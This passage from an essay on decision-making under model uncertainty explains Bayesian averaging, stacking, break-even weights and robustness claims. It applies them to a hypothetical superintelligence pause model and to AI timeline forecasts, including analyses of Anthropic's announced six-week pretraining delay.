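The next ingredient is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gave to the data y. Most models have uncertain parameters, written θ here, so the analyst averages over all the values that the model's own prior allows:

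p(y | Mk) = ∫ p(y | θ, Mk) · p(θ | Mk) dθ

Multiplying this by the prior weight, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior weight:

p(Mk | y) = p(y | Mk)·p(Mk) / Σj p(y | Mj)·p(Mj)

The averaged prediction for any quantity Δ, such as the advantage D, is then

p(Δ | y) = Σk p(Δ | Mk, y)·p(Mk | y)

Suppose an analyst considers two versions of the pause model, the original and one with a careless rival who launches at a rate of 10% a year, and gives the rival version a prior weight of 90%. A year then passes in which a rival could have launched but none did. That outcome had a probability of 1 in the original version and e^(−0.1), or 0.905, in the rival version. The posterior weight on the rival version is 0.9·0.905/(0.9·0.905 + 0.1), or about 89%. If the rival's rate were equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the rival version's marginal likelihood would be the average of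 0.951 and 0.861, which is 0.906.

The weights can depend heavily on the priors inside each model. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1, with a bell-shaped prior ten units wide. Making the prior 100 or 1,000 units wide hardly changes the estimate of the parameter, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, because the wider prior puts most of its probability on values that the data rule out. An analyst who widens a prior out of caution may therefore almost remove that model from the average.

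### Stacking and incomplete lists

Stacking chooses the weights that would have produced the best predictions. The analyst fits each model to all the data except one observation, records the probability it gives to the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. The weights are then the ones that maximise

(1/n) · Σi log( Σk wk · p(yi | all the other data, Mk) )

where no weight is negative and they add up to 1. This scores the combination as a whole, so a model can earn a large weight by doing well where the others do badly, even if it is mediocre by itself.

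The two methods differ most when the true model is missing from the list. Statisticians call a list closed if it includes the true model, even if nobody knows which one that is. The list is open if the true model is missing and nobody can write it down. In an intermediate case, called complete, people could specify the true model but prefer to use simpler ones. Bayesian model averaging suits a closed list, where each weight is the probability that a model is true. On an open list, with enough data, it still puts all the weight on the model closest to the truth.

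Yao and colleagues show this with eight models, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The data come from a curve centred on 3.4, which is not one of the eight. If ten observations average exactly 3.4, the evidence favours the model centred on 3 over the one centred on 4 by only 2.7 to 1. With 100 observations and the same average, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the analyst becomes almost certain of a wrong model. With plenty of data, stacking puts about 60% of the weight on the model centred on 3 and 40% on the one centred on 4.

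Stacking also did better in simulations with an open list of 15 regression models, each using only one of the 15 relevant variables. Bayesian averaging can perform poorly even with a closed list. When one of the 15 models used all the variables and so was correct, most methods gave it nearly all the weight once the sample was large, but Bayesian averaging did not, because of the priors on the parameters. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) offers a Bayesian justification for stacking when the true model is not on the list, so an analyst can use it without abandoning Bayesian reasoning.

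Models of AI strategy form an open list, which seems to favour stacking, but stacking needs data. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and the approximation they used to save computing time was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

### The case for averaging

Averaging lets evidence reduce the influence of poor models without requiring anyone to choose a single model. In the simulations with 15 one-variable models, even Bayesian averaging predicted better than choosing one model, although the advantage disappeared as the sample grew and one model received all the weight. Averaging also produces a single ranking of the options, which decision-makers will want when they have to act.

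Averaging also prevents a far-fetched model from ruling out an option by itself. Suppose somebody adds a model in which any launch before year eight is certain to kill everyone. With the other assumptions at their best estimates, the short pause has a regret of 1,152 life-years in that model, while the long pause has a regret of 113 in the original. The minimax-regret rule would select the long pause, however implausible people found the new model. In an average of the two models, the long pause is better only if the new model's weight is above about 9%. The new model still affects the decision in proportion to its plausibility, and a 9% chance of such a catastrophe is a good reason to wait.

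### Few outcomes to learn from

These advantages depend on having weights that deserve some trust. Even the forecasters who sell hurricane models to insurers have trouble finding such weights. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) report in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* that the standard record of hurricanes hitting the American Atlantic coast has about 300 storms, only a third of them major. British regulators require insurers to plan so that losses would bankrupt them at most once in 200 years, but there are at most 120 years of usable data.

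The weights also depend on how the analyst scores the predictions. An Australian government website describes more than 50 scoring rules and related techniques, and experts disagree about which to use. Choosing a rule can therefore be as contentious as choosing a model. Roussos and colleagues conclude that an average is a reliable guide only if the uncertainty is small and known to be small, there are enough data to score the predictions, and different scoring rules give similar results.

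No superintelligence has been launched, so an analyst can test only parts of a model, such as its forecasts of AI capabilities. Passing those tests is only weak evidence that the model is right about whether a rival would launch during a pause or how much safety work would reduce the risk. For those questions, the models' posterior weights will be close to their prior weights, which are based on judgement.

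### The weight at which the choice reverses

An analyst can instead leave the weight open and calculate where it would change the decision. At P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25, D is +105 without a rival and −29 with one. If w is the weight on the model with the rival, the averaged advantage is

D = 105·(1 − w) − 29·w

which is zero when w is about 0.78. The long pause is better below that weight and the short pause above it.

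If the analyst had used equal weights and reported only the average, +38 life-years in favour of the long pause, a minister who thinks a rival is 90% likely could not use that figure, and would not know whether disagreeing with the equal weights mattered. The minister could see from the break-even weight of 78% that it does, because 90% is higher.

The analyst can also check whether new evidence is likely to resolve the disagreement in time. Someone who starts with 90% weight on the rival would have to watch for about nine years without a rival launch before that weight fell to 78%. That is longer than the long pause, so the parties can't expect to resolve their disagreement by waiting for a rival to appear. Intelligence about actual rivals would be more useful.

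The break-even weight depends on the parameters, so the analyst should report it for several plausible sets of values:

| P0 | k | D without a rival | D with a rival | The long pause is better if the rival's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | −113 | −164 | never: the short pause wins in both |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | +53 | −41 | below 57% |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | +105 | −29 | below 78% |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | +151 | −17 | below 90% |

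At the best estimates, nobody needs to argue about the rival, because both models favour the short pause.

With more than two models, there is a boundary instead of a single break-even weight. A third version of the pause model, in which the rival uses all the published safety research, gives a D of +89 at P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25, so the short pause wins only in the careless-rival model. In the average, the long pause wins if the careless-rival model's weight is below 75% and the short pause wins if it is above 78%, however the analyst divides the remaining weight between the other two models. Between 75% and 78%, the result depends on that division.

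### Models that copy one another

Adding models to a list can change the average without adding any information. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to every published model. With one original model and one rival model, the average D at P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25 is +38. If three other teams publish the rival model with trivial changes, its share of the weight rises to 80% and the average D falls to −2.5, which switches the recommendation to the short pause.

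Yao and colleagues tested this by adding more and more copies of the curve centred on 4 to their list. Bayesian averaging gave the copies more weight and its predictions got worse. The stacked predictions changed only by rounding errors, because a copy adds no new combination of predictions. Bayesian averaging can also handle copies if the analyst uses priors that give less weight to models that resemble others. Without data, the simplest remedy is to divide the weight between families of models first, and then among the members of each family.

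Partial copies of a model are harder to recognise than exact ones. *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, describes a review of the many ways climate scientists have tried to define and allow for dependence between models. METR's timelines model shares assumptions about computing power with the larger model it came from, so averaging the two as if they were independent would count those assumptions twice.

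### A middle course that every model rejects

What an analyst averages also matters. Suppose the essential safety work takes one year in one model and eight in another, and a launch before the work is finished always fails. A successful launch scores 1,000 points, a failure scores zero, and each year of waiting subtracts 30 points.

| Pause | Work takes one year | Work takes eight years | Average with equal weights |
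|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 970 | −30 | 470 |
| 4.5 years | 865 | −135 | 365 |
| 8 years | 760 | 760 | 760 |

The best pause is one year in the first model and eight years in the second. Averaging these gives 4.5 years, which is worse than one year in both models because it is longer than needed if the work is easy and still too short if the work is hard. Averaging the inputs leads to the same mistake, because in a single model where the work takes 4.5 years, the best pause is also 4.5 years.

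Averaging the values, as in the last column, avoids this. An option that does worse than another in every model also does worse on average, whatever the weights. The average can still favour an option that no model ranks first, but such an option may be a sensible hedge.

Averaging the inputs can also mislead when there is no sharp threshold. With a 78% weight on a rival who launches at 10% a year, the two pauses in the running example are about equally good. The average rate is 7.8% a year, but in a single model with that rate, the short pause is better by 10 life-years.

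### Weighted forecasts of AI

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at Open Philanthropy, was a prominent early attempt to average over models of AI progress. She estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose impact is at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she used six hypotheses based on biology. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the lowest estimate was based on the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, with a median of about 10^28 operations after adjustments. The highest was based on the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, at about 10^41 operations.

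Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5% of the weight and the evolution anchor 10%. Another 10% went to an anchor based on the size of the human genome, and 65% to three based on neural networks with about the processing power of a brain. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low, acknowledging that the list might be incomplete. The combined forecast gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050.

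The economist David Roodman objected to the averaging. In his review, quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that the frameworks contradict one another although they are all supposed to measure the same thing. He argued that, in principle, the analyst should multiply the probability distributions together and rescale the result, as when combining several noisy measurements of one quantity.

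Suppose the training run needs about 10^30 operations under one framework and 10^40 under another, each with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. Each framework gives only about a 2% chance to the range from 10^34 to 10^36. Averaging the distributions keeps that chance at 2%, but multiplying them raises it to 52%. Roodman acknowledged that multiplying can put the result in a "no-man's-land" between the two, and he was mainly urging researchers to reconcile the frameworks. Commenters replied that the frameworks are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative AI will be like, so at most one can be right. If so, averaging is correct, and multiplying favors a middle range that is unlikely under every hypothesis.

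The choice of anchor mattered less than the assumptions all the anchors shared. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that the highest and lowest anchors largely cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. The biggest error was in algorithmic progress, which makes each unit of computation more useful. Cotra estimated it at about 30% a year, but later data suggested 200%. Together with a few smaller errors in the same direction, this led the forecast to put growth in effective computation at 3.6-fold a year, when it was actually 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the forecast rate and about 12 at the actual rate.

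Cotra set the rate of algorithmic progress separately for each anchor, but she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition for all of them. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Changing the weights could not have corrected an error that affected every anchor. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes Alexander's emphasis, arguing that estimating the necessary computation was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

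An experiment by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute also shows how shared inputs influence forecasts. They replaced Cotra's figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress with ones from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The model then gave a 35% chance of enough computation for transformative AI by 2070, compared with about 46% by 2050 in Cotra's version. Some of the new inputs already looked inaccurate by 2023.

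The weights remained a matter of judgement. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra added an anchor based on scaling up language models and gave it significant weight. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040. She described deciding how to weigh the different perspectives as "pretty fraught and stressful".

Forecasters still combine models in this way, as the *AI 2027* team did with its growth curves in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses three measures to estimate how much computation it will take to automate coding: AI companies' revenue, the time horizons of AI systems, and "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. It runs its model separately with each measure and combines the results as a weighted mixture. Uplift gets the most weight, partly because the authors find it clearer what level of uplift would correspond to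 automated coding. That is a reasonable argument, but it rests on judgement about the measures, not on how well each has predicted in the past. All three runs use the same underlying model, so the mixture covers uncertainty about how to calibrate that model better than uncertainty about its structure.

### Using more models when more is at stake

An average also hides how much the models disagree. Ten models that all put a risk at 10% have the same average as nine that put it at 1% and one that puts it at 91%. Someone maximising expected value would treat the two cases alike. Roussos and colleagues think it is reasonable to be more cautious in the second case, particularly when a lot is at stake. They propose using the confidence approach, a decision theory developed by Brian Hill, with collections of models:

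1. The analyst starts with the best model, or another central estimate, and forms wider and wider sets by adding models in order of quality or of distance from the centre.
2. The analyst groups the sets into levels of confidence. A wider set earns at least as much confidence as a narrower one inside it, because it excludes fewer possibilities.
3. The decision-maker rates the stakes and decides how much confidence a decision of that importance requires.
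4. The analyst takes the narrowest set at the required level and applies a decision rule to it.

Their example is an insurer pricing a policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten invented models put the probability between 0.61% and 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. The price must cover the expected payout plus $5,000 for the cost of holding capital, so the average gives a minimum price of $5,720. The insurer considers the stakes moderately high, so it requires medium confidence. The narrowest set at that level contains five models and runs from 0.68% to 0.76%. Using the worst probability in the set, 0.76%, gives a price of $5,760. With low stakes, the insurer would use only the best model and charge $5,700. With very high stakes, it would use nine models and charge $5,910.

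The difference from the average is small here, but underwriters told the researchers that they already add safety margins without a systematic method. Doubling the average probability, for example, would raise the price to $6,440. The confidence approach sets the margin according to how much the models disagree and how important the decision is. It also needs only a ranking of the models, so it depends less on the scoring rule than an average does.

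For the pause decision, the sets could contain different launch rates for the careless rival. The next table uses P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25, with illustrative confidence levels. The rule is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value across the set.

| Confidence required | Rival's yearly launch rate | Lowest value of the short pause | Lowest value of the long pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
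| Low | zero | 994 | 1,099 | long |
| Medium | zero to 3% | 991 | 1,042 | long |
| High | zero to 10% | 985 | 956 | short |

The choice changes as the required confidence rises, although the evidence stays the same. With averaging, the choice would depend on the weights instead. If the analyst gave the 10% rival a weight of 20% and the original model the rest, the long pause would be ahead by 78 life-years on average. A decision-maker who required high confidence would still choose the short pause, giving up that average gain to avoid a possible loss of 29 life-years. Whether this is prudent or wasteful depends on how much the decision-maker trusts the 20% weight.

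In decisions about superintelligence, it is also hard to avoid always rating the stakes at the maximum. If the decision-maker rates stakes by the worst possible outcome, every decision calls for the widest set of models, because extinction is possible whatever the launch date. The approach then loses its flexibility, and a far-fetched model can again rule out an option on its own if the analyst includes it in that set. Rating stakes by the difference between the options would avoid some of this, but the models disagree about that difference too.

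Even the widest set of models may be too narrow. Roussos and colleagues discuss climate scientists who believe that their models show only some of the possible outcomes. If so, even the full set of models deserves only low confidence, and a high-stakes decision calls for a wider range than any the models support. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has used judgement to make a similar adjustment. It describes a range covering 90% of model results as only "likely", meaning a probability above 66%, to allow for what the models leave out. AI analysts have more reason than climate scientists to widen their ranges, though they have less evidence for deciding how far.

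## Stating a claim of robustness and checking it

After running the tests, an analyst has to summarize the result in a sentence or two for someone who will act on it. "The short pause is robust" is too vague, because the tests support some versions of that claim and refute others.

### What a complete claim names

A reader needs six pieces of information to check a claim of robustness:

1. **The options.** An option is only better than something else, and adding a three-year pause changed which pause looked best.
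2. **The parameters and their ranges**, including any parameter that the analyst kept fixed.
3. **The structures**, meaning each version of the equations that the analyst tried.
4. **The criterion**, such as more expected life-years, a smaller largest regret, or at least 1,100 life-years.
5. **The search method**, with the number of runs and, for a sample, the distribution behind it.
6. **The known conditions of failure**, or a statement that the search found none.

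*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes close to this standard. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, and paying customers, and asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Both results are within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also takes computing power from capability research. Gan limits the claim to the tested rules and gives both starting risks, so a reader can see that an untested rule might do better and that the figures do not cover starting risks in between.

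Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make a much looser claim in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* about a forecast they published quickly because they considered it urgent. They write that any modelling errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions, and they ask readers for corrections. Nobody can check this claim without knowing which errors they had in mind. They had run several different models, so they could have been more specific.

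### One sentence, rewritten for each test

The next table shows what a favourable result from each test supports and what happens to the claim "the short pause is robust" in the running example.

| Test | What a favourable result supports | The claim about the short pause |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | The choice holds if one estimate is wrong and the others are right | It is better than the long pause for any P0 from 0.1 to 0.4 if k is 1, and for any k from 0.005 to 2 if P0 is 0.2 |
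| Corners | The choice holds at the extreme combinations, and throughout the box if D is monotone | It is better at all four corners, but not everywhere between them |
| Sampling | The choice holds in a certain share of the box under a certain distribution | With P0 and k uniform and independent, it is better in about 84% of the box, and by 83 life-years on average |
| Info-gap analysis | The option meets a requirement up to a certain error | It provides 1,100 life-years if both estimates are wrong by up to 54%, while the long pause allows 75% |
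| Robust decision making | The option does well outside certain conditions | It is better unless P0 is above 0.234 and k is between 0.05 and 0.94, where the long pause wins about two times in three |
| Changes to the model | The choice holds in the versions tried | It gives more life-years throughout the box with a careless rival at 10% a year, but a lower chance of survival throughout the box with no rival |
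| Averaging | The choice holds for certain weights | At P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25, it is better if the careless-rival model has more than about 78% of the weight |

The one-at-a-time claim about k depends on the full sweep, because the five basic runs tried only three values of k.

A minister would not want all seven claims. An analyst could combine the most useful parts in ordinary language:

"We counted only the life-years of people now alive and assumed that no rival launches first. We examined initial risks of 10% to 40%, and safety work that removes between 0.5% and 86% of the remaining risk each year. At our best estimates, a one-year pause is better than an eight-year pause. The eight-year pause can be better only if the initial risk is above about 23% and safety work removes between 5% and 61% of the remaining risk each year. If all the values we examined are equally likely, a three-year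 pause does better on average than either."

This wording is longer than "the short pause is robust", but a reader who puts the initial risk at 35% can see that the recommendation may not hold for them.

### Why the verdicts differ

Analysts can use the same model and the same box and still recommend different pauses:

| Measure | Short pause | Long pause | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years at the best estimates | 1,266 | 1,153 | short |
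| Lowest value in the box | 823 | 713 | short |
| Largest regret in the box | 151 | 194 | short |
| Share of the box where it is the better of the two | 84% | 16% | short |
| Largest error that still leaves 1,100 life-years | 54% | 75% | long |
| Share of the box where it provides 1,100 life-years | 86% | 90% | long |
| Largest error that still leaves 1,200 life-years | 27% | none | short |
| Chance of survival at the best estimates | 92.6% | over 99.9% | long |

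Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between finding the better option and finding one that meets a requirement, here 1,100 life-years. At the best estimates, the short pause provides 113 more life-years than the long one, but both meet the requirement. At P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.5, the long pause provides 1,146 life-years and the short one 1,077, so the difference is only 69, but only the long pause meets the requirement. The long pause provides fewer life-years in most futures but falls below 1,100 slightly less often.

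More runs would not resolve this. Until the decision-maker either sets a requirement or rules one out, the analyst can only report both verdicts.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies how to pace AI development in two steps. It first weighs how a pause affects risk. In its model, a month's pause adds a month of exposure to the current danger, but safety research done in that month gives protection later. At the starting values, the protection from the first month is worth about fifty times the added exposure, so a short pause is better than none. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only adds exposure. The study then keeps only the choices that satisfy both a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development. A long pause could therefore lower the risk more than a short one and still be ruled out because it misses the deadline.

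### One reversal against many passes

"The short pause is better everywhere in the box" is a claim about infinitely many combinations of P0 and k. It is false because the long pause leads by 105 life-years at P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25, even if the short pause does better in a million other runs. If a million runs had found no reversal, the claim would be strongly supported but not proven, because a reversal could still lie between the tested points. Proving it requires a mathematical argument that also covers the untested points. For example, if D were monotone in both parameters, four runs would be enough.

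An analyst should check a reversal before announcing it. It might come from a coding error or an impossible combination of values. The combination above, for example, would be impossible if k were always five times P0. The reversal might also be too small to matter. A lead of 0.1 life-years would refute the claim without giving anyone a reason to choose differently, so a claim with a tolerance is often more useful. In the running example, an analyst could say that the short pause is at most 151 life-years worse than the long one anywhere in the box.

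A weaker claim can still hold after someone finds a reversal. The short pause is still better in 84% of the box under uniform sampling. A critic who found the reversal would have shown that the original claim was too broad, but not that the long pause is the better choice.

### How much testing a decision needs

Testing only extreme values is sometimes reasonable. If a company can reverse a decision within weeks at little cost, it may learn more from trying the option than from another month of modelling. If little is at stake, the analysis can cost more than the mistake it might prevent. The corner test is complete if the analyst knows the relationship is monotone, as in Carlsmith's chain of probabilities.

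Extreme values are also a good place to start looking for a counterexample, even when the decision calls for a much more thorough search. If the range for P0 had gone up to 50%, a single run at that value would have refuted the claim that the short pause always wins. If the claim holds at the extremes, it could still fail elsewhere in the range.

Launching superintelligence is irreversible and high-stakes. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that regulators cannot rely on evaluating failures afterwards when a single failure is irreversible. It suggests, as an example, limiting each AI company to about a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, and compares this with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, the AI limit is about 14,000 times as high per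 hour. The paper calls this limit enormously high, but says that even this level may be extremely difficult to achieve.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, also conclude that critical decisions need much more detailed justification. They use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for its purpose, and recommend that analysts list their simplifications and defend each one for the decision at hand. The pause model, which leaves out rivals, is true enough to explain why intermediate safety progress favours waiting, but not to advise one company on whether to pause alone. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios, one involving a fictional robotics company, but have not yet shown that it can measure how well a real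 decision-maker understands a decision.

Other warning signs are a disputed range, a sponsor who wants a particular answer, and a result close to zero. For example, the short pause passed its one-at-a-time test by only 12 life-years when the initial risk was 40%, which was reason enough to test it further.

An analyst with time for only one more step should look for another option before refining the ranges for P0 and k. If the decision-maker could learn P0 and k exactly and then choose the better of the two pauses, the average gain over always choosing the short pause would be about 9 life-years per person under uniform sampling. Adding the three-year pause gains 29 without any new knowledge.

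### When models agree

The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that scientists who have to simplify should study the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He summed up this approach as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He called a result that the models share a robust theorem, because it does not seem to depend on the details of any one model.

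Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves the result only if one of the models is known to be true. If all of them are false, they may agree because of something they have in common rather than anything in the world. In the running example, the original pause model and the careless-rival model both favour the short pause at the best estimates. But both count only life-years. If the measure is the chance of survival instead, the original model favours the long pause.

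Agreement between models can be much weaker evidence if they might share an error. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and that a model supports it with a probability of 80% if it is true and 30% if it is false. Support from one model raises the claim's probability to 73%, and support from five independent models raises it to more than 99%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the models share a flaw that makes them support the claim whether or not it is true. The claim's probability is then 79% whether two models agree or five do. Unanimous support from more models also makes the shared flaw more likely, which cancels out the benefit of adding them.

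The independence of the checks therefore matters more than their number, as a recent AI forecast illustrates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, reports that its three measures for forecasting automated coding led to similar dates, and describes this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecasts were robust. Because all three measures went into the same model, the agreement suggests only that the choice of measure matters little. The authors' overall forecasts were much further apart, with medians from November 2027 to January 2030.

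Less than three months later, METR assessed how fast Anthropic was making progress. Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to imply that AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model-based forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They looked for the error in both the model's parameters and its structure, without reaching a strong conclusion. Saltelli and colleagues cite the historian Naomi Oreskes on this difficulty. A failed prediction from a complex model doesn't show whether the data, the equations or the code was wrong.

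The November forecast draws on a wider set of models. Their central dates for an AI that makes all human AI researchers unnecessary range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the models still depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's reports about its own work, so they could share an error.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments too. Counting that computing power as a separate cause reduces AI's share to less than half. If the shares are multiplicative, AI's contribution to a doubled pace falls from a factor of about 1.7 to less than about 1.4. This would affect every forecast that uses the 80% figure. It would have less effect on a forecast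 that simply extends the recent pace, because such a forecast doesn't depend on what caused the acceleration.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

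The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The checklist helps to establish what this figure means:

| Part of the claim | The six-week estimate |
|---|---|
| Options | Delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues, compared with no delay |
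| Parameters | A distribution of results, of which two to three days is the median |
| Structure | The AI Futures Project's modelling of AI progress |
| Criterion | Days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Search method | Simulation |
| Known weakness | Probably underestimates the delay by a small amount |

The project's main model runs many simulations with different parameter settings. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) explains that only some of these settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Even so, a distribution of settings is a better test than a single set of values. When AI Futures Project compared limits on computing power in August, it used the median parameters of two of its forecasters.

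The structure probably matters more than the settings. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, the company catches up with where it would have been, so the pause has no lasting effect. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-week pause costs the full 42 days. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between. An analyst can turn this choice into a parameter by letting c be the share of the lost time that the company recovers:

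delay in days = 42·(1 − c)

A delay of two to three days corresponds to a c of about 93% to 95%.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives reasons to expect a high value, though it discusses a different proposal, a limit on how well pretrained models may predict text. Companies can keep discovering better algorithms during such a limit and use them to catch up quickly once it ends. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later stages of training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Both arguments apply to Anthropic's delay, because the company's other research continues, but neither is precise enough to show whether the value is 95% or 80%. At 80%, the delay would be about eight days.

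Lifland's comparison between two policies is less sensitive to c. He considers the six-week delay less important than a rule that the company wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. He estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the two-week figure, his ranking holds as long as c is above two thirds, so the estimate in days could be wrong by a factor of four without changing which policy causes the longer delay. A structure with less catching up might also change the effect of the waiting period, so a full check would recalculate the effects of both policies.

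In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves and found that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This is broadly consistent with Lifland's figure of about four weeks, although his figure is for a different milestone. The agreement is useful evidence that outsiders can run the model and get similar answers, but it can't show whether the model is right about catching up, because both results rely on the same equations.

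A more independent check would need a different model of AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers one in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model assumes that AI cannot set off a self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone. Under these assumptions, halving the growth of computing power for a year would leave AI about six months behind. Delaying one training run is a much smaller intervention, so this figure cannot directly replace Lifland's estimate, but a model with the same structure could produce a second estimate.

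The analysis supports the claim that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a few days at the median. It does not support the claim that pauses achieve little. Lifland himself thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

The figure also doesn't contradict Amodei, who measured the delay differently. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, even if the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only days. The delay was meant to make the next model safer, but neither measure shows how much safer it will be. To estimate that, an analyst would need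 to know what the company's security and alignment teams can achieve in the extra time.

### Acting on a flawed model

After finding the errors in the *AI 2027* model, titotal warned against basing major decisions on such forecasts and recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI. This is sensible advice if such plans exist. But someone who ignores a flawed forecast and carries on as before is also relying on a model, usually an unstated one in which little changes, and that model should be tested in the same way.

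A forecast can also be too weak to support a date and still strong enough to support an action. Suppose that preparing early gains B if powerful AI arrives soon and costs C if it doesn't. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of an early arrival is above

C/(B + C)

If the gain is nine times the cost, the threshold is 10%. A model whose median is wrong by several years may still be good enough to show that the probability is above 10%. If the gain equals the cost, the threshold is 50%, and the same errors could easily reverse the decision.

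In AI governance, people disagree about B and C as well as the probability. Officials who prepare for AI to arrive early may lose credibility if it doesn't, and find it harder to get people to listen later. If they wait and AI arrives early, they may have no time to prepare for mass unemployment or the misuse of weapons technology.

There may also be no plan that works well in both cases. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years might take a job in a state government now, while someone who expects it in thirty years might do better to build expertise first. A compromise could do badly either way, as the 4.5-year pause did.

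The case for acting on a flawed model is strongest when the action is easy to undo. A computer science student who leaves university to work on AI safety can usually go back if the forecast is wrong, but a government that permits a launch because the model estimated a 7% risk of catastrophe cannot reverse that decision after a catastrophe happens.
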